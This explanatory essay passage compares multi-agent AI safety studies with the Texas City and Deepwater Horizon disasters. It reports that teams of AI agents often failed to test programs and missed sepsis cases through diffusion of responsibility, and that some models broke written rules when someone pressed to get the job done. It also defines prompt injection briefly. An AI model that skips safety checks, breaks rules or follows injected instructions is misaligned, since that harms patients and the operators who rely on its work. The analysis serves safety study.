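So each agent or team had to decide how far to favor safety over cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. An operator can't predict a team's behavior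 from the model's behavior alone.

The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it if they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap and a smaller share of the gap on the news task.

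Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. A group chat helped only some models. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one programmer became safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any part of it. With both changes, the teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task.

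The group that accepted the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon had some of the same problems as the agents, whose group chats and mutual review often failed. Its members talked at length, and their wish for consensus blurred who was responsible. But Don Vidrine, BP's well site leader, already had the final say, and he gave way because he came to believe a false explanation, the bladder effect. A safety lead who believed it would also have accepted the test.

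The agents also faced an explicit trade-off between safety and cost, whereas the men thought they were deciding whether the well was sealed. Every agent in a team ran the same model, while the men worked for different companies, and the supervisors deferred partly to the drilling crew's experience.

The study fits other parts of the two disasters better. Nobody at Texas City was responsible for comparing what went into the tower with what came out. On the rig, the mudlogger Joseph Keith worried about the overlapping jobs but told no one. BP's engineers emailed the abandonment plan to one another, but no one examined the risk as a whole. In each case, someone responsible for the whole job, with the authority to stop it, might have made a difference.

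### Is normalization of deviance happening with AI?

Srinivasan and colleagues cite Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster as an example of well-meaning groups producing bad outcomes. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance to the companies that build and use AI. He uses the term for a "gradual and systemic over-reliance" on language models' output, especially when the models act as agents. He considers the models inherently unreliable and warns that the industry is getting used to the warning signs.

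In a post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) connects this with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. He asks whether anyone will care about the weakness before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

One objection is that relying too much on a tool is not necessarily deviance. Vaughan's term applies only when a group has departed from a standard. It fits if a company requires a person to read each command before an agent runs it, and the staff gradually start approving commands unread. If the company never had such a rule, the better comparison is with Texas City, which had no limit on consecutive shifts.

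Another objection is that a practice may have caused no harm because it is fairly safe. The 18 startups before the explosion are a reason not to infer safety from a lack of harm, but they don't prove that such practices are dangerous. Rehberger was not working backward from a disaster, so he avoids the usual complaint about hindsight, but he also can't yet show which shortcuts are dangerous. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by counting how often people approve agents' actions without checking them.

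### How far do office tests apply to a refinery or a rig?

These results apply best to the office work. Much of what went wrong in the two disasters involved paperwork. Maintenance staff closed work orders for a broken alarm, reviewers approved a trailer without the required analysis, and supervisors initialed checks that nobody had completed. An agent that handled these forms would face the same conflict between a written rule and someone who wants the job finished. Some models had high violation rates, which is a good reason not to give them such work without independent checks.

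The tests are much weaker evidence of how an agent would interpret a gauge. An agent can know every rule and still misunderstand what is happening in a tower or a well. Liang and Groll (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected an agent to commercial simulation software and concluded that expert oversight was still necessary because of oversimplification and calculation errors.

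Industrial customers also "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while the best models "could be at 85%," according to Honeywell's chief technology officer, quoted in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If those figures are taken literally, customers would accept one error in a million decisions and the models would make 150,000. These are an executive's round numbers, but they help explain why plants keep people and interlocks in charge.

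None of these agent tests measures drift, because drift builds up over repeated operations and each test run starts afresh. A direct test would give an agent the written startup procedure and the records of 18 startups in which operators had ignored the procedure without harm, then ask the agent to run the nineteenth. Researchers could vary the number of uneventful startups in the records and see whether the agent became more willing to overfill the tower as that number rose.
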